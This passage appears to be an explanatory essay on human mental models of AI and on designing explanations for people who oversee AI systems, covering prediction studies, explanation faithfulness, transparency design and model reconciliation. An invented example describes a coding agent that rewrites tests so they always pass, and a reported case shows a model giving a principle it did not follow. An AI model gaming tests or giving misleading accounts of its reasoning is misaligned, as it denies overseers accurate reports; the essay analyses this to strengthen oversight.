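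*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025), a more recent study, asked people to make economic decisions that have no correct answer, such as ones about risk or sharing money. Participants then predicted what a chatbot would choose on a user's behalf, and earned a bonus if their predictions came close to GPT-4o's average choice.

In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants also predicted choices like their own. He and colleagues describe both errors in one formula. If *a* is a person's own choice, *m* the average person's choice and *b* the difference between the AI's choice and that average, the person predicts

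*ρa* + (1 − *ρ*)*m* + *rb*.

Someone with accurate beliefs has *ρ* = 0 and *r* = 1, and so correctly predicts that the AI will choose *m* + *b*. Suppose people on average put $40 of $100 into a risky investment and the AI puts in $80, so *m* is $40 and *b* is $40. With invented values of *ρ* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.25, someone who would invest $60 expects the AI to invest $60, and someone who would invest $20 expects it to invest $40. The $80 would surprise both, and the more cautious person would be hurt more by letting the AI decide.

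Participants with more experience of generative AI did not predict its choices better. Participants projected their own choices onto other people about as much as onto the AI, but they predicted other people's choices more accurately.

### Predicting a model from its own explanation

A user can also ask a model to explain its answer. If the explanation is informative, it should help her predict the model's answers to related questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls this property counterfactual simulatability. Newer studies, such as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), collect one prediction without the explanation and one with it, then compare them to measure what the explanation added.

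Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran this test with 28 people. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a variation of that question, first without and then with GPT-4's explanation. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The gain in accuracy was about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance, though Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people. The rise in confidence is much larger, but some of it may come from considering the same question twice.

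Participants' notes suggest that an explanation helps when it is relevant to the answer being predicted. One explanation mentioned programmes that provide free or cheap school lunches, and a participant used this to predict an answer about whether students are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations were persuasive but irrelevant. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

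Language models seem to gain much more than people do from the same kind of explanation. In Hong and Roth's study, a stronger model's predictions improved by about 15 percentage points on average and a weaker one's by about 31. The comparison is rough because these averages include explanations from two models besides GPT-4, but it is a reason not to assume that explanations that help language models will help people.

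That matters for the most favourable result so far. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two respects. Five other language models made the predictions. Mayne and colleagues report the share of possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

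(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

A rise from 80% to 84%, for example, is a fifth of the possible improvement. The explanations achieved 11–37% of the possible improvement, depending on which model wrote them. Hong and Roth's participants achieved about 5% by the same formula, although on a different task. Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanations helped slightly more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. So a model's own explanations seem to contain some information about the model itself, as well as plausible reasons for the answer.

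But 5–15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors were wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

### Errors that an explanation could target

Even a common error is worth targeting only if some true statement would correct it. Many people expect an AI that is good at one task to be good at related ones, as a person would be, but a useful correction is hard to write. Telling an overseer that success on hard tasks does not guarantee success on easy ones makes her more cautious but doesn't tell her which tasks to check. She needs to know which tasks the system fails at despite doing similar ones well, and someone has to measure that again for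 each release.

Telling people that a long explanation is no sign of a correct answer might lead them to distrust every long explanation, including those of correct answers. It may be better to shorten the product's explanations and match their wording to a tested measure of confidence.

People who project their own preferences onto an AI make different wrong predictions, but a single explanation could correct them all. It would state that a system with no information about a user's preferences cannot adapt its choice to them. It could also include an example of what the system actually chooses.

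People seem to share a wrong rule about reasoning traces, but researchers have no reliable rule to replace it. An explanation can tell overseers that a step's wording does not show how much the step mattered. It can also teach them to treat a model's stated reason as a guess and test it on a changed case. Swapping the men and the women in the car dilemma, for example, would have shown that GPT-5.2 did not follow the principle it gave.

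## Design projects that apply the method to AI systems

Several teams have designed explanations of AI products by comparing what specialists know with what users believe. They worked mostly on everyday products, such as a fitness app and a guide for conference attendees. They chose the content largely by asking users what they would like to know, whereas the original method works out which beliefs affect a decision.

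### A fitness app that explains its training plans

Malin Eiband, Hanna Schneider and colleagues at LMU Munich developed one such process with Freeletics, the maker of a workout coaching app, and published it in 2018 as *Bringing Transparency Design into Practice*. The app's Coach builds each training plan from the user's profile, past performance and inferred fitness level, along with other users' data (Eiband 2019, *Supporting Users in Understanding Intelligent Everyday Systems*). Users see the plan but not how or why the Coach produced it.

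*Designing for Empowerment* (Schneider, 2018) lays out the five stages of the process, with the people and methods for each. A "transparency team" runs all of them.

| Stage | Main question | Who joins the team | Suggested methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert mental model | What can the company explain? | Employees | Workshops, interviews |
| User mental model | How do users make sense of the system now? | Users | Surveys, interviews, drawing tasks |
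| Target mental model | Which parts of the algorithm do users want to see? | Users | Focus groups, card sorting |
| Prototypes | How and where can the interface show them? | Employees | Brainstorming, sketches, working prototypes |
| Evaluation | Has users' mental model reached the target? | Users | Interviews, thinking aloud, questionnaires |

At Freeletics, the team built the expert model in workshops with employees. It consists of the algorithm's "key components", such as the input data, the calculation steps and the resulting plan. The team then compared this model with the users' model and recorded the differences. From these, users picked the information they found most relevant, interesting and helpful, and chose how much detail they wanted. The designers tried out ways to present it that fitted the company's design rules and how people move through the app. In the evaluation, the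 team elicits users' mental model again, this time with the prototype, and returns to the design if the model still differs from the target. Eiband reports a dataset of 40, presumably participants, and notes that the team treated the Coach as a fixed "snapshot" to have something definite to compare users' beliefs with.

Letting users choose makes sense for a fitness app, where an explanation nobody wants to read is useless and a mistaken belief may do little harm. But an overseer's interest is a poor guide to what she needs explained. A radiologist might be curious about how her tool recognises blood and bored by the vendor's twice-yearly updates, even though only learning about the updates would change how she reads a scan. Eiband limits her work to systems that laypeople use for everyday tasks, which she distinguishes from high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis.

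A company's interests can also affect what the expert model includes. Schneider notes that companies may want to meet transparency rules without revealing their algorithms, and the process allows them to leave out details to protect intellectual property. Leaving out formulas is probably harmless, but a company could use the same allowance to leave out where its system fails, which is what overseers most need to know.

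The evaluation stage compares users' beliefs with a target. Another of Eiband's experiments suggests that this is better than asking users whether they trust the system. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, used a prototype that recommended meals. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones, and the third saw sentences that began with words such as "because" but added no information. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. Groups of ten are too small to show that the two kinds produce equal trust, but a designer who measured only trust could easily have shipped the empty version. Even if users' beliefs matched the target, that would not show that users train more safely or that overseers catch more errors.

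Freeletics also discovered a false belief among its users without needing interviews. According to Freeletics' *AI and algorithms*, people asked to talk to the Coach so often that the company wrote a help article explaining that it is not a real person. Any vendor could easily search its support questions for misconceptions before starting interviews. Like chat logs, though, support questions reveal only beliefs that lead people to ask something.

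The same weakness affects a rival process, in which designers start from users' questions about an AI system and build a feature to answer each one. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) applies it to a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare, but leaves out the final design and the last round of user research for proprietary reasons. In *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?*, Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann (2021) sorted 222 papers by the questions they assume users have, and observed that researchers had not always got these questions from actual users.

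### A self-driving car and a conference guide

Two later projects followed the Munich process, and both show how easily it can leave out false beliefs. In *I Drive — You Trust*, Wiegand, Schmidmaier and colleagues (2019) used it to explain a self-driving car's unexpected behavior. In eight interviews, experts divided the car's work into perceiving, deliberating and acting. Then 16 people rode in a driving simulator while counting the people in a video. In one scene, the car slowed down because a deer was behind a tree. In another, it stopped at a green light because an emergency vehicle might cross.

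After each scene, participants described what had happened. They then saw a picture of the scene with nine kinds of element, such as detected objects, their predicted movements and the range of the car's sensors, and removed the elements they did not need. When they described the scene again, their awareness of the situation had risen significantly.

This is weak evidence for the process because there was no control group. Participants were busy with the video and then saw a picture with the deer in it, so naturally they could report one afterwards. A single sentence about the deer might have worked just as well.

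The treatment of wrong beliefs is more troubling. Wiegand and colleagues cite one participant's belief that a self-driving car can foresee dangers as an example of people overrating the car. They left such mistaken beliefs out of the target model, so the explanation was never meant to correct them. Risk communicators would have made this belief one of the first to correct, because a driver who holds it might stop watching the road. A picture of where the deer is likely to run could even strengthen the belief.

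Tsai and Brusilovsky (2019), in *Designing Explanation Interfaces for Transparency and Beyond*, applied the process to a system that recommends people to meet at academic conferences. The system uses five measures of similarity, such as shared co-authors and the distance between two people's institutions. The developers supplied the expert model. For the user model, the researchers invited 89 people who had used the system to take a survey, and 14 responded. But the survey asked how they wanted an explanation to help them, for instance to trust the system or decide faster, so the researchers had no user beliefs to compare with the expert model.

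They condensed the answers into 19 possible features of an explanation, and 15 graduate students who had never used the system sorted these by importance. Thirteen of the 15 rated a friendly, easy-to-use interface as very important. Only four gave that rating to being able to judge whether the system is right, and eight called it unimportant or irrelevant, so the researchers dropped it. This may be reasonable for someone looking for people to talk to at a conference, where a bad recommendation does little harm, but an overseer would need that feature more than any other on the list.

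The students then ranked 25 designs, five for each measure, in sessions of 80 to 100 minutes. For the distance measure, they slightly preferred a map with a route and travel time between the two institutions. The system uses only distance, so this design could have given users a new false belief that travel time also counts. Tsai and Brusilovsky acknowledge that a controlled study must still test whether their designs produce the target model.

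None of these projects completed all five of the original steps for people who oversee an AI system and then tested the finished explanation against a control.

### Explanations for a particular audience and purpose

Merry, Riddle and Warren (2021), in *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence*, object to calling any model explainable without saying to whom. Programmers often treat a regression, a formula that adds up weighted factors, as inherently explainable. A statistician can understand one, but a patient who wants to know how to lower his risk of heart disease probably cannot, and even the statistician could not understand a regression with 10,000 terms.

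Their definition therefore requires designers to state an explanation's purpose, its audience and its language, which can include charts as well as words. A good explanation expresses the model accurately, in language the audience understands, and helps achieve the purpose. Merry and colleagues apply the definition to charts in a New Zealand handbook for family doctors. The charts turn a model of heart disease risk into coloured grids by age, sex, smoking and other factors. They are less precise than the model, but a doctor can use them with a patient during an appointment.

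Stating the purpose also determines what to test. One of their examples is LYNA, a neural network that highlights possible cancer in microscope images of lymph nodes. If the highlights are meant to help pathologists find cancer, Merry and colleagues would test them in a randomised trial. If they are meant to help researchers understand what makes tissue look cancerous, it would be better to check whether they lead to new hypotheses.

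Merry and colleagues support their definition with argument and worked examples, but did not test it on users. The definition also fits targeted explanations imperfectly. It says an accurate expression must allow someone to reproduce the model's results, at least roughly. The radiologist needs to be told "Your corrections do not change this tool", but nobody could reproduce a scan reading from that sentence. The definition also doesn't require designers to find out what false beliefs the audience holds. A designer of explanations for overseers could keep the requirement to name a purpose and an audience, add a requirement to identify the audience's existing beliefs, and drop the requirement that someone be able to reproduce the results.

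### An invented example: approving a coding agent's changes

A *coding agent* is an AI system that takes a written task, edits a software project's files and submits the changes for approval. In the following example, a company's engineers review these changes. The company, the agent, the engineers' beliefs and all the figures are invented.

The reviewer decides whether to approve the change, send it back or spend longer examining it. She sees the changed code, the agent's summary and the results of the project's automated tests, which check whether the code behaves as it should. The explanation is meant to help her stop faulty changes without holding up sound ones.

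**The expert model.** The company's engineers draw a short influence diagram:

- task and instruction file → agent's code → faults in the code
- faults in the code, agent's edits to the tests → test result → reviewer's decision
- faults in the code, reviewer's decision → faults that reach customers

They check the arrows against the agent's behaviour instead of relying on the vendor's description. For instance, they give the agent a task that makes an existing test fail and see whether it repairs the code or rewrites the test. They also leave a comment on one change and see whether the agent follows it in the next task. In this example, the agent sometimes rewrites tests and follows earlier comments only if somebody has copied them into the instruction file.

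**The interviews.** Merry and colleagues distinguish interviews that take place where people use their mental model from those held elsewhere. Here the interviewer sits with each reviewer at her desk, with a recent change on the screen, and uses prompts such as these:

- "Tell me what happens between giving the agent a task and seeing its change."
- "Talk me through how you decided about this one."
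- "You mentioned the tests. Tell me more about those."
- "What do you expect the next time it gets a task like this?"

The last prompt avoids the words "learn" and "remember", which could suggest the idea to the reviewer. The interviewer should also ask who else checks the change. Merry and colleagues point out that it may be more dangerous when two people each think the other is responsible for a critical task than when both think they are responsible. For example, a reviewer may approve a change quickly because she believes a security team will read it, while the security team relies on her to check it.

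Suppose the interviews reveal two false beliefs. Belief A is that the agent learns from comments on its earlier changes, which leads reviewers to stop looking for mistakes they have already corrected. Belief B is that a passing result means the code passed the tests the team wrote.

Belief B is dangerous because a reviewer who holds it sees the same green tick whether the change passed the team's own tests or the agent rewrote the tests so that they would pass anyway. Suppose that 25% of the agent's changes contain a fault, and that the team's own tests catch 80% of the faulty changes and never fail a sound one. Of every 100 changes, 80 then pass, and five of these are faulty, so a pass lowers the chance of a fault from 25% to about 6%. If the agent has rewritten the tests, the chance is still 25% after a pass.

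**The survey.** The company asks all its reviewers to mark statements, some true and some false, on the five-point scale from the radon study:

- "If the tests pass, they are the same tests that were there before the agent started." (false)
- "The agent will take account of my comments on its last change, even if nobody adds them to the instruction file." (false)
- "The agent reads the instruction file at the start of each task." (true)
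- "The agent can run the tests before it submits a change." (true)

### Ranking the gaps

The survey shows that 70% of reviewers hold belief A and 30% hold belief B. It would be natural to start with the more common one, but what matters is how much harm each belief does. A rough score is

share of people who hold the belief × share of decisions it would make wrong × cost of a wrong decision.

The middle term is the share of decisions that someone would get wrong because of the belief. For belief B, suppose that in 40% of its changes the agent rewrites the tests so that they always pass, and that 25% of these changes are faulty, the same rate as for the rest. Then 40% × 25%, or 10%, of all changes are faulty but pass tests that cannot fail. If a reviewer with belief B would approve all of these and a reviewer without it would catch them, the belief causes a wrong decision on 10% of changes.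 Belief A matters only when the agent repeats a mistake that the reviewer has stopped looking for, say in 2% of decisions.

| Gap | Who has it | Decisions it makes wrong | Cost of each | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the agent learns from comments | 70% | 2% | 50 | 0.7 |
| B: a pass means the team's own tests passed | 30% | 10% | 50 | 1.5 |
| C: not knowing how the model was trained | 90% | 0% | 50 | 0 |

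The score is the average loss per decision across all reviewers, so belief B does about twice as much harm as belief A, even though fewer than half as many people hold it. The explanation should deal with B first. It can leave out gap C, even though that gap is the most common.

The figures will be less certain than they look in the table. If the company estimated the middle column by examining 200 past changes and found four cases for A and 20 for B, the true shares could plausibly be 1% to 5% for A and 7% to 15% for B. A's score would then be between about 0.3 and 1.8, and B's between about 1.0 and 2.2. These ranges overlap, so the company should examine more changes before it gives up on A.

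The formula also assumes that an explanation corrects both beliefs equally well. If tests showed that a draft corrected A in 90% of the people who held it but B in only 30%, the expected gain would be 0.63 for A and 0.45 for B, so A would come first. A writer might reasonably respond by improving the passage on B.

Some problems that rank high should not be left to an explanation. Suppose 5% of reviewers wrongly believe that the agent cannot reach the customer database, and that this mistake matters in only one decision in 1,000 but causes a loss of 20,000 units when it does. The score is 1.0, higher than for A. The company would do better to remove the agent's access to the database than to write a paragraph about it.

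### The explanation and its test

The first draft might read:

> The agent can change the tests as well as the code. If it has changed the tests, a pass may be no evidence that the code works. Before you rely on a pass, you can check for changed test files. If there are any, you can run the old tests on the new code or read the new tests first.

When reviewers read this aloud, some conclude that the agent cheats and say they would reject any change that touches a test. That would stop faulty changes but also many sound ones, because new features often need new tests. The writer therefore adds, "Many good changes include new tests, so an edited test is a reason to look closely at a change, not to reject it." In a short passage on belief A, the writer can then tell reviewers to use the instruction file for any comment they want the agent to follow in future.

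The company could also have the review screen mark every change that edits a test. The reviewer may have forgotten the explanation by the time she needs it, but the mark would appear right then. She still has to know why an edited test matters, or she may learn to ignore the mark.

To test the explanation, the company randomly assigns reviewers to read it, a generic explanation of the same length based on the vendor's documentation, or an unrelated text. Someone who wrote none of the three texts picks 40 past changes, 10 of them faulty, the same proportion as in the company's records. Some of the faulty changes and some of the sound ones include edited tests. The reviewers then make final decisions on all 40 under their usual time limits.

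If the explanation works, its readers will approve fewer faulty changes with edited tests than the other groups do, and about as many sound ones. If they also reject more sound changes whose tests the agent never touched, the explanation has shifted their criterion toward rejecting changes in general. The company should repeat the test with new changes after six weeks to check whether the effect fades, as it did with the mussels message.

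Such a trial needs more people than many companies have. Suppose reviewers normally approve 40% of faulty changes and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 25%. If each reviewer sees 10 faulty changes, the company would need about 30 reviewers in each of the three groups, or 90 in all, allowing for the similarity between one person's decisions. A smaller company could drop the group that gets the unrelated text, but should keep the one that gets the generic explanation.

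### Time, new releases and different reviewers

A design project can take months, and an AI vendor might release several new versions of its product in that time. *From Bubbles to Lists* (2025) describes a tool that grouped similar legal documents for lawyers checking a company before a deal. Users could not see why documents were grouped together, so the designers studied what the lawyers meant by "similar documents" and built a series of prototypes. This work took eight months and involved 27 users.

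Chazette, Klünder and colleagues (2022) are more optimistic. For *How Can We Develop Explainable Systems?*, they reviewed 79 papers, interviewed 19 software professionals and concluded that companies can fit the design of explanations into their existing development processes. But the professionals were planning for an imaginary maker of self-driving cars, so they did not have to find the time or money to do this work.

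People's beliefs about an agent probably change more slowly than the agent does, so the interviews may remain useful for several releases. The facts in the expert model need checking at each release, but the company can automate much of this. In the invented example, it would rerun the task with the failing test on every new version. If the agent stopped rewriting tests, the company would withdraw the warning about them, because an outdated warning would waste reviewers' time and might make them distrust good results.

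An average can also hide differences between groups of reviewers. If there are equal numbers of newcomers and experienced engineers, the 30% who hold belief B might consist of 55% of the newcomers and 5% of the experienced engineers. The score for B is then 2.75 among newcomers and 0.25 among experienced engineers. If 70% of both groups hold belief A, its score is 0.7 in each, so newcomers should read about the tests first and experienced engineers should read about the comments first.

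The same explanation can also affect people differently depending on what they already believe. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, found that showing people how a system worked helped those who had no mental model of it, but those who already had one could become fixated on the system's flaws and lose confidence. An experienced engineer who has trusted the agent more than its reliability warrants ought to lose some confidence, but one whose trust was about right might start rejecting sound changes. The company should therefore report its trial results separately for newcomers and experienced engineers, which requires still more reviewers.

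Writing two versions of a page takes little work once the survey has shown who believes what. Writing a separate version for each reviewer by hand would be impractical, but software could in principle infer each reviewer's beliefs from her decisions and choose the explanation to show her.

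## Formal models of what an explanation should add

Software needs an exact rule for choosing what to explain to a particular reviewer, and researchers have developed two. In *model reconciliation*, from research on robots that plan their own actions, the robot gives a person the fewest corrections that make its plan look right to her. In *Bayesian teaching*, from research on learning, a program favours the examples most likely to lead her to the truth. Both rules start from a gap in her understanding that somebody has already identified, for instance through interviews.

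### Correcting the picture behind a plan

A planning program searches for the lowest-cost sequence of actions that reaches a goal, using a model of the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, changes and costs. Earlier programs explained a plan only in terms of this model. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) calls this kind of explanation a soliloquy. It may satisfy an engineer who knows the model, but other people often have a different picture of a robot and its surroundings, so the robot's plan may look like a mistake to them.

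Let *R* be the robot's model, *P* the person's picture of it, and *π* the robot's plan, which is the cheapest in *R*. An explanation is a set *E* of corrections to *P*, all of them consistent with *R*. It is *complete* if *π* is also the cheapest plan in the corrected picture:

*C*(*π*, *P* + *E*) = min *C*(*π′*, *P* + *E*),

where *C* is the cost of a plan and the minimum is over all plans *π′* that reach the goal. A *minimal* complete explanation is one with the fewest corrections.

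Suppose a hospital robot carries medicines from the pharmacy to a ward. It goes through the lobby, which takes seven minutes, while its operator expects it to use the main corridor. In this invented case, her picture differs from the robot's model in five ways:

| | Operator's picture | Robot's model |
|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | Open, 4 minutes | Blocked |
| Basement route | 10 minutes | 12 minutes |
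| Battery life | 8 hours | 10 hours |
| Maximum load | 15 kg | 20 kg |
| Storeroom door, on none of the routes | Unlocked | Locked |

The operator thinks the robot is wasting three minutes by going through the lobby. Learning the truth about the basement, the battery, the load and the storeroom would not change her mind, because she would still believe the robot could take the main corridor in four minutes. Once she learns that the corridor is blocked, she can see that the lobby is the fastest route left. "The main corridor is blocked" is therefore a complete explanation, and no shorter one exists.

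Five differences can form 32 sets of corrections. The 16 that include the blocked corridor are all complete, even the one that lists every difference. To find the smallest complete set, a program first checks whether the robot's plan is already optimal in the operator's model. It then tries each single correction, then each pair, and so on, and stops at the first set that makes the plan optimal. Here it needs at most six checks. Chakraborti and colleagues' program would need only two, because it first tries corrections that concern the robot's plan or the plan the operator expects.

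This is similar to ranking gaps by their effect on decisions, but it considers only whether one plan is the best. The operator is still wrong about the battery life, which might matter when she schedules the night shift. If a plan already looks best in a mistaken picture, the minimal explanation is empty. The radiologist would get no explanation when her tool reports a scan as clear, because she believes the tool has learned to find small bleeds and therefore finds a clear report plausible.

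A complete explanation can also stop working when the person learns something else. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. Someone who knows none of this will see the tuck as a wasted step. The minimal complete explanation is that the robot cannot move with its arm out. But if she later learns that the torso must also be down, she will think the plan lacks a step. A *monotonic* explanation remains complete after any further corrections. The shortest one here has two facts, that the torso must be down and that tucking the arm lowers it. It leaves out the fact that the robot cannot move with its arm out.

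Minimal explanations can still be long. In four block-stacking problems with ten differences each, they contained two or three corrections, but in four logistics problems with five differences each, they contained four or all five. Minimal explanations can also take a long time to find. For one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten. A faster version of the search with a simpler check stopped at three corrections in two of the logistics problems, where a complete explanation needed five. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* proves that a yes-or-no version of the problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, a class of problems that computer scientists believe are harder than NP-complete problems.

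### Experiments with a rescue robot

*Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) reports two experiments with a simulated robot that searches a damaged building. The robot's model includes the rubble that now blocks the way and the new paths opened by collapsed walls, but its human commander has only the old map.

In the first experiment, 22 people played the robot. Each explained 12 routes by marking changes on a teammate's outdated map. Twelve participants could mark whatever they thought relevant, and they mostly marked every difference. The other ten were told to use as little information as possible, and they mostly produced minimal complete explanations. People can evidently find the short explanation but do not look for it by default. However, the maps had few differences and nobody was short of time, so marking everything took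 little effort.

In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the route shown on each of 12 maps was the best one or only one that would work. They gained 50 points for a right answer, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for asking for an explanation. Most participants who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly. When the explanation proved only that the route would work, they generally recognised that too.

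The experiment does not show how much the explanations helped, because the analysis left out people who did not ask for one, and no comparison group judged the same routes without explanations. Participants were told they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible route, but the robot never proposed one, so the experiment did not test whether explanations help people stop an unworkable plan. Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown, but because the robot was so dependable, their answers do not show whether they would have trusted an unreliable one less.

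Participants' requests for explanations did not always match the theory's predictions. About 40% of the time, they did not ask for one even though their map contained a better route than the robot's. About a third of the time, they asked even though the robot's route was the best on their map. The theory assumes that a person can find the cheapest plan as well as the program can, and Sreedharan and colleagues concede that people's limited ability to make inferences probably explains why participants sometimes failed to ask.

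A robot can avoid explaining itself by taking the route the commander expects, if that route is passable. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) report the tradeoff in an earlier account of the second experiment, also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. On average, the robot's own best plans had a cost of 5.5 and took 2.5 corrections to explain. Plans that matched the commander's map needed no corrections but had a cost of 16. A compromise had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction. For a hospital robot, one sentence about a blocked corridor is probably less of a burden than a long detour on every trip.

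The form of a correction matters as well as its content. In *VizXP*, Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues (2022) found that people understood such explanations better from a visual display than from text. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that one plan may have several minimal explanations, and that users value some more than others although the theory treats them as equivalent. According to Sreedharan and colleagues, people seem to prefer corrections about what an action does.

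### Choosing examples that teach

Some beliefs are easier to change with examples than with a list of facts. In Bayesian teaching, the teacher has a model of how the learner draws conclusions and picks examples *x* according to

P(*x* chosen) ∝ P(truth | *x*).

The right-hand side is the probability that the learner would give to the truth after seeing *x*. If she is choosing between the truth and one false belief, Bayes' rule gives

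P(truth | *x*) = P(*x* | truth) P(truth) / [P(*x* | truth) P(truth) + P(*x* | false) P(false)].

Suppose the radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance that her tool does not learn from corrections, and the vendor can show her one of two misses. The first is a very faint bleed. The tool misses 90% of bleeds like it, and she thinks a tool that had learned would still miss half of them. The second is a clearer bleed, much like one she corrected last month. The tool misses 60% of these, but she thinks a tool that had learned would miss only 10%.

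After the first example, she gives the truth a probability of

0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.58 ≈ 0.31.

After the second, she gives it

0.6 × 0.2 / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.60.

The faint bleed is the more typical miss, but she learns more from the clearer one because she would not expect it from a tool that learns. Even three independent misses like the faint bleed would raise her belief only to 0.59. A vendor who followed the formula and had only these two examples would pick the clearer bleed about 66% of the time, since 0.60 / (0.31 + 0.60) ≈ 0.66. A vendor who wanted the best example would always pick it.

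### Expecting an AI to see what people see

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) applies the theory to a neural network that classifies photographs. Participants saw a photograph and two categories, and predicted which category the network would choose. The network classified one photograph, of a barn with a weathervane, as a flagpole.

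Some participants saw four more images, two from each category. In the "helpful" conditions, a program had chosen these to lead a simulated learner to the network's answer. Some also saw *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to the network's answer. For the barn, the map highlighted the weathervane. The researchers derived these maps from the same theory by treating each pixel as a small example.

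The analysis covered 631 people in 15 conditions. Each made 150 predictions without feedback, and the network had misclassified 100 of the photographs. The main comparison was between people who saw no explanation and people who saw both helpful examples and maps:

| Share of the network's answers predicted | No explanation (76 people) | Examples and maps (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 49.8% | 55.0% |
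| Network right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Network wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |

Without an explanation, people mostly predicted that the network would give the right answer. Yang and colleagues call this *belief projection*, meaning that people assume the AI will see what they see. Someone who recognised every image and always projected would predict all of the network's correct answers and none of its errors, scoring 33% overall. Consistent with projection, familiarity with the categories helped people predict the network when it was right and made them worse at predicting it when it was wrong. A study by He and colleagues found something similar when people predicted a chatbot's economic choices.

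However, projection may have been a sensible guess here. Participants knew that the network sometimes made mistakes, but not that it had misclassified two thirds of these photographs. Someone shown only a picture of a barn would naturally predict that any reasonably good classifier would label it "barn".

Much of the improvement also looks like a change of criterion. Predicting the true category means expecting the network to be right. Without an explanation, people expected this for 85.3% of its correct answers and 67.5% of its wrong ones. With examples and maps, the figures were 78.9% and 56.0%. *d′* rose only from about 0.60 to 0.65, while the criterion moved much further, from about −0.75 to −0.48. These are rough estimates from group averages, and they ignore cases where people did not recognise the image. Expecting more errors makes people's predictions more accurate when two thirds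 of the answers are wrong, but if the same rates held for a network that was right 90% of the time, the explanation would have lowered people's accuracy from 80% to about 75%.

Saliency maps made people better at predicting the network's errors but worse at predicting its correct answers. Helpful examples beat random ones when the network was right but made no significant difference when it was wrong. The simulated learner's response to a set of examples predicted how well people would do only for photographs that the network had classified correctly. Yang and colleagues' conclusion that their program is well calibrated to human users seems too strong, because its forecasts failed on the network's errors, which an overseer most needs to recognise.

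### What both theories take for granted

Both theories require the truth to be known. Model reconciliation treats the robot's model as the truth, though Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that this model may be wrong. If a faulty sensor reports rubble in an empty corridor, a complete explanation will persuade the operator that the detour is necessary. The explanation at least gives her a reason she can check, for instance by asking a nurse on that corridor. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that further dialogue could then correct the robot's model.

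Few AI systems have a model that anyone could write out as a list of facts. Bayesian teaching can work without such a list, since Yang and colleagues needed only the network's answers. But examples chosen to convey what the network will answer do not necessarily convey whether the answer is right. A radiologist, for example, can already see her tool's reading and wants to know whether to believe it.

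Even when the program's model is explicit, an optimal plan may be impossible to compute. No algorithm can find one for every system that combines separate actions with continuously changing quantities, such as a battery's charge. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), which deals with these systems, questions whether an explanation needs an optimal plan.

The theories also require knowing what the person believes. Chakraborti and colleagues say that a robot would have to learn this, then assume that it already has. The assumption is more reasonable for rescue teams, because everyone starts with the same blueprint. Yang and colleagues did not measure their participants' beliefs beforehand either. Their simulated learner was almost the same network as the one they were explaining. This may be why it failed on the network's errors, since a learner with the same blind spots is easily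 led to the network's wrong answer, while a person can see that the picture shows a barn.

If the vendor misjudges what the learner believes, it may choose an example that teaches her little. Suppose the radiologist believes that her tool learns slowly, so that it would still miss the clearer bleed half the time. Seeing that miss would raise her belief in the truth only from 0.20 to 0.23, not to 0.60.

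Sreedharan and colleagues offer two ways for a robot to explain a plan when it is unsure of the person's mental model. If it is unsure whether the person knows each of *k* facts, there are 2ᵏ possible models. The robot can give a longer explanation that works for all of them, or first ask questions to rule some out. If the hospital robot does not know whether the operator has heard about the corridor, it can tell her anyway or ask. The researchers tested these methods on computer-generated problems but not in their experiments with people.

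Later papers disagree about whether to estimate the person's mental model. *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* (2024) warns that assuming perfect knowledge of the person can produce worse explanations, and reviews methods for estimating the person's model. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls assuming such knowledge unrealistic for robots that help people, because describing everything they believe would be cumbersome for them. Its robot infers the person's model through dialogue. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) rejects modelling the recipient, arguing that nobody could verify the estimate. Its system reconciles reports about the state of the task and records the source of each piece of information. This is easier to check, but a record of the task would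 not reveal that the radiologist misunderstands how her tool works.

### A language model as the teacher

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a language model work out during a conversation what a user knows and where she is confused, offer explanations she has not asked for, and adjust them as she replies. She would in turn form a better mental model of the AI. They call this *agentic interpretability* and contrast it with *inspective* methods, in which researchers examine an AI system from outside the conversation, often by looking at its internal workings.

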